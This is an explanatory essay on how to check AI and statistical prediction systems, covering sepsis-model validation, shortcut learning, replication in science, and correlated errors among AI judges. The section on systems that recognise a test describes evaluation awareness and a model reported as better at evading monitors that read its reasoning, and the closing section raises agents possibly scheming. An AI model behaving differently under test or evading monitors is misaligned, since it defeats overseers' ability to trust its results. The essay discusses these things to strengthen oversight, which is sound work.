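A well-documented example is a model that warns hospital staff which patients may be developing sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, supplies the model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the first version as a statistical formula that combined data such as laboratory results and medication. More than half of US hospitals use the tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic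 sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Researchers usually score a sepsis prediction model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, from studies at three sites. When Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, they got 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of the stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had it.

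*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a result similar to Michigan's. It combined three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. The results differed between sites by far more than chance could explain. According to the University of Michigan, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. So even an average over nearly a million cases is a poor guide to how the model will do in a particular hospital.

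Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. Similarly, before the official blames a poor result on local conditions, she has to check that the vendor's test and hers used the same definition of a burst.

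The second version of Epic's sepsis model ranks patients better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. However, accuracy still varied a lot between institutions, and staff still got many false alerts. The study advises each hospital to run its own validation before relying on the model.

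A hospital that takes this advice also has to decide what counts as one case, because the model updates its prediction many times during a hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when each stay was scored once, but 0.62 when every prediction was scored separately. The share of alerts that were correct also fell, from 14.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who gets an alert has to act on that one prediction, so the per-prediction figures describe her situation better.

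Conditions can also change within a single hospital. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan Hospital had switched off the first version in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. A city's conditions can change too, such as when it raises the water pressure or has its first hard winter in a decade. The official can compare this year's pipes, pressures and temperatures with those in the test, and she should be suspicious if the list suddenly doubles in length. Neither precaution will reveal a change in something the city doesn't record.

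### Shortcuts that work only in the test data

A system can also have a good record without having learned anything about the condition it is supposed to detect. Part of the first sepsis model's apparent skill seems to have come from doctors' own suspicions. Kamran and colleagues found in 2024 that its accuracy fell sharply when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Once a doctor has ordered tests and drugs for an infection, a model that uses those orders as input can easily predict the infection, but the doctor no longer needs the prediction.

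In the standard example of such a shortcut, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but only about 0.82 on images from Indiana.

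Neural networks could also identify which hospital an image came from almost without error. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark the patient's left or right side, since hospitals use different tokens. Knowing the hospital helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia, which was nearly thirty times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.86. Zech and colleagues couldn't show exactly how much of the network's score came from recognising the hospital, but if much of it did, one would expect a weaker result in Indiana, as they found.

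Shortcuts also occur within a single set of images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. Most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it, which is easy to see on an X-ray. The AUC was 0.94 among images with a drain but 0.77 among those without one, which include the patients whose collapsed lung a doctor might have missed.

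A blind test misses a shortcut that works on both the training cases and the test cases, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Suppose the city's northern depot recorded pipe diameters in inches, the southern depot used millimetres, and the north has the older mains. The system could learn to flag any main measured in inches, and it would do reasonably well on any past year the official chose. If the city then converted all its records to millimetres, the predictions would get worse, although the pipes had not changed.

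The official is unlikely to guess that inches are the problem, but she can still look for the effect by testing the system separately on the northern and southern mains. Every diameter in the northern district is in inches, so the unit can't help the system tell a bad main from a good one there, and its score will fall if it relied heavily on the unit. Testing on another city's records is a more general precaution, since that city probably has different filing habits. But it may also have different soil, so a poor result could be due to the soil rather than to the system's reliance on filing habits.

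### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory tests were accurate, and repeating them would only have produced more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust in ordinary traffic.

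Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but something similar could arise in advanced AI models without anyone intending it. Models often show signs of recognising that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the model, covers such findings. A revision to it cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reviews the card for a later version. That card reported more signs of evaluation awareness than before, and found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

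A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If it does, the bounds on its error rate no longer hold, because they assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Adding more test cases doesn't solve this problem if the model recognises those as tests too.

The official has little reason to worry about this with a simple model that takes in a row of pipe data and returns a probability, because the model has no information about why anyone is asking. She would have more reason to worry if the city used a general-purpose AI agent that could search the city's files, read its emails and decide which mains to investigate. She should then give more weight to checks on a random sample of the agent's ordinary work than to its test results, as the researchers in West Virginia did with the cars.

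### When experts' opinions stand in for outcomes

Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals all of these failures, but some outcomes arrive too late for that. The city might ask the system whether the new plastic under Canal Street will last eighty years, and the official will have retired long before anyone knows. She could compare the system's answer with the opinions of several engineers, but that would show only whether the system agrees with them.

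AI developers have the same difficulty when they want a model to judge research. A good proposal may take years to show results, and it may never become clear whether some research on the risks of future AI systems was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 per cent, counting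 only preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident. This was agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, so the rise wasn't simply due to two people persuading each other.

For the final benchmark, they kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent. All the other models scored in that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

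These low scores have more than one possible cause. Swapping the order of the two proposals, which has nothing to do with research judgement, changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

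A future model that reached 77 per cent would agree with an experienced researcher about as often as another researcher does. A laboratory could use it to greatly reduce how much its staff have to read. But this wouldn't show that the model can tell which research will succeed, because nobody has shown that the researchers can. They seldom get the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for trusting an expert's intuition. They also had only 90 minutes for the first scoring of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

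The choice of pairs also creates a reference class problem. Baig and colleagues reasonably dropped the pairs that left researchers unsure, since those labels would have been mostly noise. But an overseer is most likely to want a model's help with pairs like these, and agreement on clear pairs is weak evidence about unclear ones.

A model could also match the labels by using a shortcut. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often reasoned from which techniques particular researchers liked. This might raise a model's score without making it a better judge of research. Conversely, a model that judged research better than the researchers did would lose a point each time it was right and they were wrong.

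The recorded discussions suggest roughly how often more careful experts would help. About 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, a mistake that a second reading can fix. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work. Running the experiment might resolve those disagreements even if further discussion doesn't.

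*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) took this approach by scoring models on experimental results. Each of its eight tasks sets a research problem in AI development. The model designs a series of experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert attempts, so it needed less than half as much computing for experiments to reach the same result. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. But this kind of test can show that a model is better than the experts, which measuring its agreement with their labels can't do.

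The Sherburn benchmark measures how efficiently a model makes progress on a given problem, while the TASTE benchmark tests whether it can tell which of two proposals is worth pursuing. It would be convenient if skill at the first task carried over to the second, because results on the first arrive within days.

### Training on a task that people can score

Many plans for training AI systems on hard problems rely on this kind of transfer, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why it is hard to confirm. They distinguish the true task, which developers want the system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

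A system that predicts the results of honesty tests well may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour, so it is reasonable to hope that it can also design good experiments. But it could also predict the results well if the tests measured something other than honesty. To find out whether the skill has transferred, someone has to judge the experiments that the system designs. Anyone who could do that reliably could have used those judgements to train the system to design experiments directly, although training it to predict results might still take fewer resources.

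Bowkis and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will transfer, or they could find better ways to judge the true task, perhaps with a method like debate. Both remain open problems. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about changes between training and use, because a developer can keep training the system on the new cases it meets. That is a good answer for water mains, where new bursts keep providing correct labels. But if no outcome ever shows whether the system did the true task correctly, the developer can only keep training on the proxy.

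Their argument rules out confirming the transfer directly, but not finding weaker evidence for it. If skills have transferred between many pairs of tasks where people can score both, that is some reason to expect them to transfer from a task people can score to one they can't. The strength of that reason again depends on whether the scored pairs resemble the new pair.

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 used a small AI model as a stand-in for a human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. If the strong model had merely copied its teacher, it would have learned the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues measured how much better it did with this formula:

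(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, the weak model might be right 60 per cent of the time, while the strong model reaches 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 per cent when trained on correct ones. The strong model has then recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap. In the most striking result, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5. This required a training method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. The method worked less well in other settings, such as predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

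On an optimistic reading, the strong model already had the relevant knowledge, and even poor labels were enough to bring it out. Burns and colleagues warned that this might be easier in their experiments than in the future. The strong model's training data probably included a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for tasks that nobody can do. A very capable model might also learn to imitate its human overseers' mistakes, which could be easier to predict than a small model's. The formula requires the correct labels, so nobody can calculate it for the tasks where the method is most needed.

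By 2026, developers were using AI agents to improve the method. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for ways to train strong models using weak ones as teachers. In the newer work, Claude trained small models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, and its best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks measure each of those failures, so the agents had a score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents will eventually devise the scores as well. A flaw in such a score could affect all the research that relies on it, and might be harder for people to spot than a flaw in a score they devised themselves.

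Researchers studying tasks that nobody can judge need substitutes with known answers, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest two. One is to use tasks that experts can judge but laypeople can't. For example, officials without engineering training could assess reports on damaged pipes with the help of an AI system, and engineers could then mark their assessments. This would show whether a method of oversight helps people beyond their own competence, but not whether it still works when the engineers can't judge the reports either. Questions that no expert can answer may be hard for different reasons.

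The other suggestion is to use finished research that is newer than the model's training data. Researchers could give a model the notes from halfway through a completed project, ask it what to conclude or try next, and compare its answer with the project's findings. Few such projects exist for recent models. There are more for older models, but those models are weaker, so the results may not apply to the ones people use now. Finished projects are also unrepresentative, because they exclude questions that nobody managed to settle.

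To apply this idea to Canal Street, the official could ask the vendor to train a copy of its system only on records from before 1980, when PVC was still a fairly new material for water mains in many cities. The vendor could then have the copy predict how long the PVC mains would last and compare the prediction with more than forty years of repairs. A general-purpose chatbot would be useless for this test because its training data includes how PVC turned out. If the copy's prediction was accurate, the official would have evidence that the system can predict how long a new material will last from its first few years of use. She would still need an engineer to tell her whether the new plastic ages as PVC does.

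## What independent repetition and agreement can show

Even if the copy trained on pre-1980 records predicted the life of PVC correctly, that would be one result from a company that wants to sell its software. The official would have more reason to trust it if another team got the same result from other data. Scientists call this replication, and since about 2010 they have run hundreds of replications to find out how many published findings can be repeated.

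A direct replication repeats the original study as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way. Suppose the system's developers report that mains under bus routes burst more often than others. Another team could replicate this directly by running the same analysis on a different city's records, or conceptually by attaching gauges to pipes under busy and quiet streets and measuring how much they flex. If the gauge readings support the claim, the finding probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one method. If they don't, the claim's supporters can blame the change of method, so a failed direct replication is harder to explain away.

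Even a direct replication differs from the original study in some way. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama in its materials. Someone repeating it today has to choose between Obama and the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of Obama mattered to the original claim.

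### How a false regularity gets reported

Some false findings are due to chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose they test 100 possible regularities about pipes, of which ten are real, and their studies detect eight of the ten. On average, between four and five of the 90 false ones will also pass, so more than a third of those that pass will be false.

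Selective reporting hides the problem because readers hear about the twelve or so successes but not the other tests. Tyner and colleagues collected every claim they could find in 200 papers, and 2,747 of the 3,066 claims (about 90%) were statistically significant. Researchers would have to be remarkably good at predicting results for that share to reflect every test they ran.

Flexible analysis lets more false regularities through. Someone studying pipes has to decide which years to include, whether a leak counts as a burst and what to do about missing records. If she tries five independent analyses and reports whichever one gives a significant result, a false regularity has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent, chance of passing. About 20 of the 90 false regularities would then pass, along with nearly all of the ten real ones, so two thirds of the reported findings would be false. Analyses of the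 same data overlap, so the real increase is smaller. This can happen without dishonesty, since a researcher may sincerely believe that her second analysis is better than her first.

An AI system that searches thousands of combinations of inputs runs the same risks on a larger scale. A blind test protects against them only if nobody has used the test cases to choose between versions of the system.

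### How often findings recur

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Of 97 findings, 36 replicated, meaning that the repeat study gave a significant result in the same direction. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from these two prestigious journals, and a higher share replicated, 13 of the 21. Effects averaged about 75 per cent of their original size in the successful replications and were near zero in the unsuccessful ones. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) lists seven such projects, with success rates from 30 to 78 per cent.

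The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. For SCORE, Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which means that a factor that had seemed to account for about 6 per cent of the variation in an outcome accounted for about 1 per cent.

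Some of that fall would have happened even if every finding were real. The project repeated only positive results, and a study is more likely to get a positive result when luck exaggerates the effect.

The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The most generous measure pools the new data with the old, so the original result counts as evidence in its own favour. Under the strictest, a replication succeeds only if the original effect lies within the range of plausible values estimated from the new data, and most original effects were too large to fall within that range.

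SCORE also checked whether findings survive a second look at the same data. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the results:

| Check | Data | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | 54% of 143 papers matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Same | Other reasonable choices | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion, 34% nearly the same effect size |
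| Replicability | New | Same | 49% of 164 papers |

The first row should be close to 100 per cent, since it involves no new data or decisions. When researchers had shared both their data and their code, 91 per cent of papers matched at least approximately, compared with only 38 per cent when the checkers had to rebuild the data from public sources. Similarly, if the official's vendor won't give an independent analyst the test records and the code that scored them, the analyst may fail to reproduce the error rate even if it is correct.

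AI systems can now do much of this checking. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse data from published studies, starting from a set of 180. The model reached the original conclusion in 80 per cent of the cases they could compare. On a subset that people had also reanalysed, it reached the original conclusion 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for people. The higher rate doesn't necessarily make the model a better checker. Because the studies were already published, its training data may have included some of their conclusions, which would make its agreement weaker evidence.

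### Blaming the replicator

When a replication fails, the original researchers often reply that the replicators lacked the tacit skill to do the experiment properly. There is good evidence that such skill exists in laboratories.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had already got working. He reported in 1974 that nobody had succeeded from written instructions alone. Every team with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and even that didn't guarantee success. The successful builders didn't know about some of the things that mattered. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short, and people who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without realising it was important.

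The laser builders could tell when they had failed, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Collins found a harder case among physicists looking for gravitational waves. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, which could mean either that their detectors were bad or that there was nothing to detect. To judge whether a detector worked, physicists had to know whether it should be picking up waves, and they needed a working detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Physicists eventually rejected Weber's claim, but in Collins's view the failed replications couldn't have settled the matter by themselves.

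Two well-known scientists later appealed to craft skill to criticize the replication movement. The cancer biologist Mina Bissell warned in *Nature* in 2013 that many experiments depend on delicate techniques, and that newcomers who fail at them can unfairly damage a colleague's reputation. She wanted replicators to consult the original laboratory and, if necessary, visit it. The psychologist Jason Mitchell went much further in a 2014 essay, arguing that failed replications have essentially no value as evidence. His reasons were that an experiment can go wrong in countless ways and that the most likely explanation of a failure is always that the replicator bungled something.

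Bissell's laboratory and one in Boston were trying to sort the same kinds of cells from breast tissue, but for a long time their results didn't match. They eventually found that one laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously while the other rocked it gently. Once they had found this difference, anyone could test whether it mattered.

Mitchell's argument is weaker because it applies only to failed replications. The original researchers can bungle an experiment too, and selective reporting makes their mistakes more likely to be published when those mistakes produce an interesting result.

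In 11 of the Open Science Collaboration's replication studies, the original researchers had objected to the plan beforehand and the replicators hadn't fully addressed their objections. Only one of the 11 replicated, and critics took this as a sign that bad plans explained many of the project's failures. Ebersole and colleagues tested this explanation on ten of these studies, where it looked strongest. They revised the plans, sent them to experts for formal review before collecting any data, and then had several laboratories run the old and new versions. Altogether, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites.

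The expert review made almost no difference. The typical correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones. None of the old versions gave significant results and two of the ten revised versions did, but about nine of the ten should have if the original effects had been real and as large as reported. The effects in those two were on average 72 per cent smaller than the originals.

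This doesn't refute Collins, because the experts improved a written plan, and written plans weren't enough for the laser builders. But these experiments required much less manual skill than building a laser does. In one of them, participants read a passage denying that people have free will and then had a chance to cheat. The correlation was 0.50 in the original study and 0.05 in the revised version. It is hard to see how skill in handing out a reading passage could explain that difference. Ten studies can't show that poor technique never explains a failure, but after this result, anyone who offers that explanation should have to say which technique was at fault and why it matters.

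### When an appeal to skill can be tested

Suppose a second city tries the pipe system and gets a list no better than chance. The vendor replies that the city's staff prepared the records badly, because preparing them takes a feel for the data that only the vendor's people have. This could be true, but the official should ask how anyone could have known, before seeing the list, that the records were badly prepared. If the only accepted sign of good preparation is a good list, the vendor's claim can't be tested, because any failure can be blamed on preparation.

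To avoid this, the vendor and the city need a sign of competence that doesn't depend on the disputed result. One such sign is a positive control, an effect that everyone agrees a competent experiment should find. Cast-iron mains break about ten times as often as PVC ones, so the vendor could agree in advance that well-prepared records must show a large difference between the two. If the records show it and the list is still useless, poor preparation becomes a much less convincing excuse, though it remains possible because finding a large effect takes less skill than finding a subtle one.

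Physicists developed a more demanding version for their later gravitational-wave detectors. A few people secretly added fake signals to the data. In September 2010 the rest of the team noticed what looked like a real wave, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning it was fake. The episode showed that the team could find a signal of that kind if one arrived, so its failure to find others was informative. The method works only if the fake signals resemble real ones. Collins had already raised this objection to attempts to calibrate the detectors of Weber's day.

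If the vendor insists that nobody else can acquire the skill, its own staff can take a blind test and prepare the old records however they like. Their results can show the skill even if nobody can teach or describe it. The official shouldn't accept a skill that works only when its owner already knows the answers.

### Guessing which findings will hold up

Replications are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict their outcomes, sometimes by asking laypeople. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59 per cent of the time when given only a short description of each study, and 67 per cent when also told in words how strong the original evidence was.

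Laypeople predicted replication most accurately when they felt surest. *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?* (Singal, 2019) reports that the finding they thought least likely to replicate was that looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* lowers belief in God by an average of 20 points on a 100-point scale. It didn't replicate. They also correctly predicted that people avoid charities that spend much of a donation on administration. In the Social Science Space interview *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou suggested that researchers collect more evidence for results that laypeople find very hard to believe.

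That is a sensible use of 59 per cent accuracy, but it would be risky with pattern-based claims from AI, because a system is most useful when it finds something people wouldn't have guessed. An official who rejected every surprising entry on the list would be left with the old pipes she already suspected.

Laypeople also needed the short descriptions that experts had written. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) gave 405 people the abstracts and methods of 89 psychology studies in the original wording. The participants read carefully, correctly reporting the number of people in the experiment 92 per cent of the time. But their average prediction of replication was above 50 per cent for every study, when only 36 replicated, and the studies they rated higher were no more likely to replicate.

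Experience in evaluating research may not help people much in predicting which claims will replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared beginners with people who had such experience. After group discussion, beginners classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly and experienced participants 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 29 claims with usable replications, 19 held up, so someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right 66 per cent of the time.

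Prediction markets have a somewhat better record. Researchers buy and sell contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability of success. Wang and colleagues report that markets in four earlier projects had an average accuracy of 73 per cent, against 66 per cent for surveys of the same kind of expert. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, from the SCORE programme, also found 73 per cent for markets, and 68 per cent for structured group discussion, but could check its predictions against only 37 replications. In Ebersole and colleagues' experiments, market prices were almost unrelated to the outcomes. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) finds that markets tend to be too optimistic and that a simple statistical estimate is an inexpensive alternative.

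Automated predictors have improved from a poor start. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three AI systems commissioned by SCORE could tell replicable claims from the rest. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. In the first, no team got a better Brier score than it would have by giving every claim a 50 per cent chance. All 15 teams beat that baseline in the second round, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. But its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 beat it in the third, which used claims about health behaviour from a different project.

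The third-round predictions did contain information about which claims would replicate. Claims that teams rated in their top fifth replicated 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those in the bottom fifth. However, this comparison uses each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, which inflates the results of any team that entered several. The replication rate also fell from 55 per cent in the second round to about 46 per cent in the third, a small example of distribution shift, and many of the models' predictions seem to have been based on the old rate.

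For now, such a predictor could help the official decide which of the developers' claims should be replicated first. It couldn't replace the replications, because its scores are also pattern-based claims, and she would need new replications to check them.

### What a successful replication leaves open

Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication can share a flaw that produces the same misleading result each time. Suppose several teams find that water mains under bus routes burst more often. The buses may have nothing to do with it, because bus routes tend to follow old main streets, which tend to have old pipes. This would be true in almost every city where someone repeated the study.

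Whether this matters depends on the decision. Bus routes are a useful cue, whatever the reason, if the official only wants to know which mains to inspect. But if the city is thinking of moving the buses to protect the pipes, she needs to know the cause, and repeating the same study won't establish it. Comparing pipes of the same age and material would help, but measuring bursts before and after the city changes some routes would be better.

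Replication can also leave it unclear how widely a finding applies. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues that researchers in his field routinely make claims far broader than their experiments support. One of his examples is the finding that people who describe a robber's face in words become worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 participants, but they all used the same video of a robber. They measured the effect very precisely for that video. A video of a different robber in different light might have given a different result, and adding more participants couldn't reveal this.

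The experiment sampled many people but only one video. The official can look for the same imbalance in the vendor's evidence. If the vendor reports successful tests in ten cities but its staff cleaned the records in all ten, the tests cover only one way of cleaning records. If all ten cities have cold winters, the tests provide little evidence about a warm city.

### Ten judges who count as two

The easiest way to get a second opinion on an AI system's claim is to ask another AI system. But if ten models all predict that the Mill Street main will burst, the official may have fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence, because the models may make the same mistakes.

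Suppose two systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about pipes and each is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions and agree on about 820, so about 1 per cent of their shared answers will be wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they will both be wrong on about 55 questions and agree on about 910, so about 6 per cent of their shared answers will be wrong. That is lower than the 10 per cent error rate of each system alone, but higher than the 1 per cent the official might have hoped for.

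With more judges, there is a simple formula for how much the correlation costs. Let each judge's score have an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, and let every pair of judges have errors with correlation ρ. The average of *n* such scores has an error with variance

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

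*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. With a correlation of 0.1, ten judges would count as about 5.3. A few judges that make different errors are therefore more useful than many that make the same ones. The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every judge overstates every risk by 10 points, the average will also be 10 points too high.

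Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above what random guessing would produce. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. These studies tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the exact figures have probably changed. But the trend is bad for oversight because it suggests that a second model's opinion becomes less independent as models improve.

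The official can measure the correlation for her own case by giving two vendors' pipe models the same blind test and counting how often they are wrong about the same mains. If both vendors trained on the same national database, she should expect a lot of overlap. A listening device on the pipe may be much less accurate than a good model, but its mistakes come from traffic noise, not gaps in the archive. Its agreement with the model may therefore be stronger evidence than the agreement of nine more models. Asking one model the same question ten times provides the least evidence, because it mainly tests whether the model is consistent.

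### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Measuring correlated errors requires cases with known answers. Economists have looked for methods that don't need such cases, mostly to get honest reviews from people, and these methods are called peer prediction. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original scheme in 2005. It uses a formula to turn each person's report into a forecast of another person's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Someone who looked carefully at a product has information about what others will notice in it, so under the right conditions honest reporting earns the best expected score.

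Simply rewarding agreement wouldn't work, because everybody could give the most common answer without looking. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a correction. Suppose two inspectors each rate several mains as good or bad. An inspector gains a point if her rating of a main matches her colleague's, and loses a point if her rating of one main matches her colleague's rating of a different main.

Suppose half the mains are bad and each inspector, working independently, judges 80 per cent of them correctly. Two inspectors agree about the same main when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their reports on different mains match half the time. An honest inspector therefore averages 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points. An inspector who calls every main good averages zero, because her reports match her colleague's equally often on the same main and on different mains.

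The scheme can also reward judges for agreeing about something other than the truth. If both inspectors call a main bad whenever it lies under an even-numbered block, they always agree when they judge the same main and agree half the time when they judge different mains. They average 0.5 points, nearly three times the honest score. Human inspectors would have to conspire to do this. AI models wouldn't need to, because models trained on similar data may already share a false belief, such as that old pipe is always bad, and the scheme would reward them for it. The guarantees assume that judges' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed, and the measurements of language models cast doubt on that assumption.

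The city could dig up a random sample of the mains and score those reports against what it finds. This would penalize shared errors, but it again requires known answers, and some questions have none that a person could look up.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues think that correlated evidence could be especially dangerous in AI safety research. In their example, AI agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next, more capable agent is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But all ten may rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

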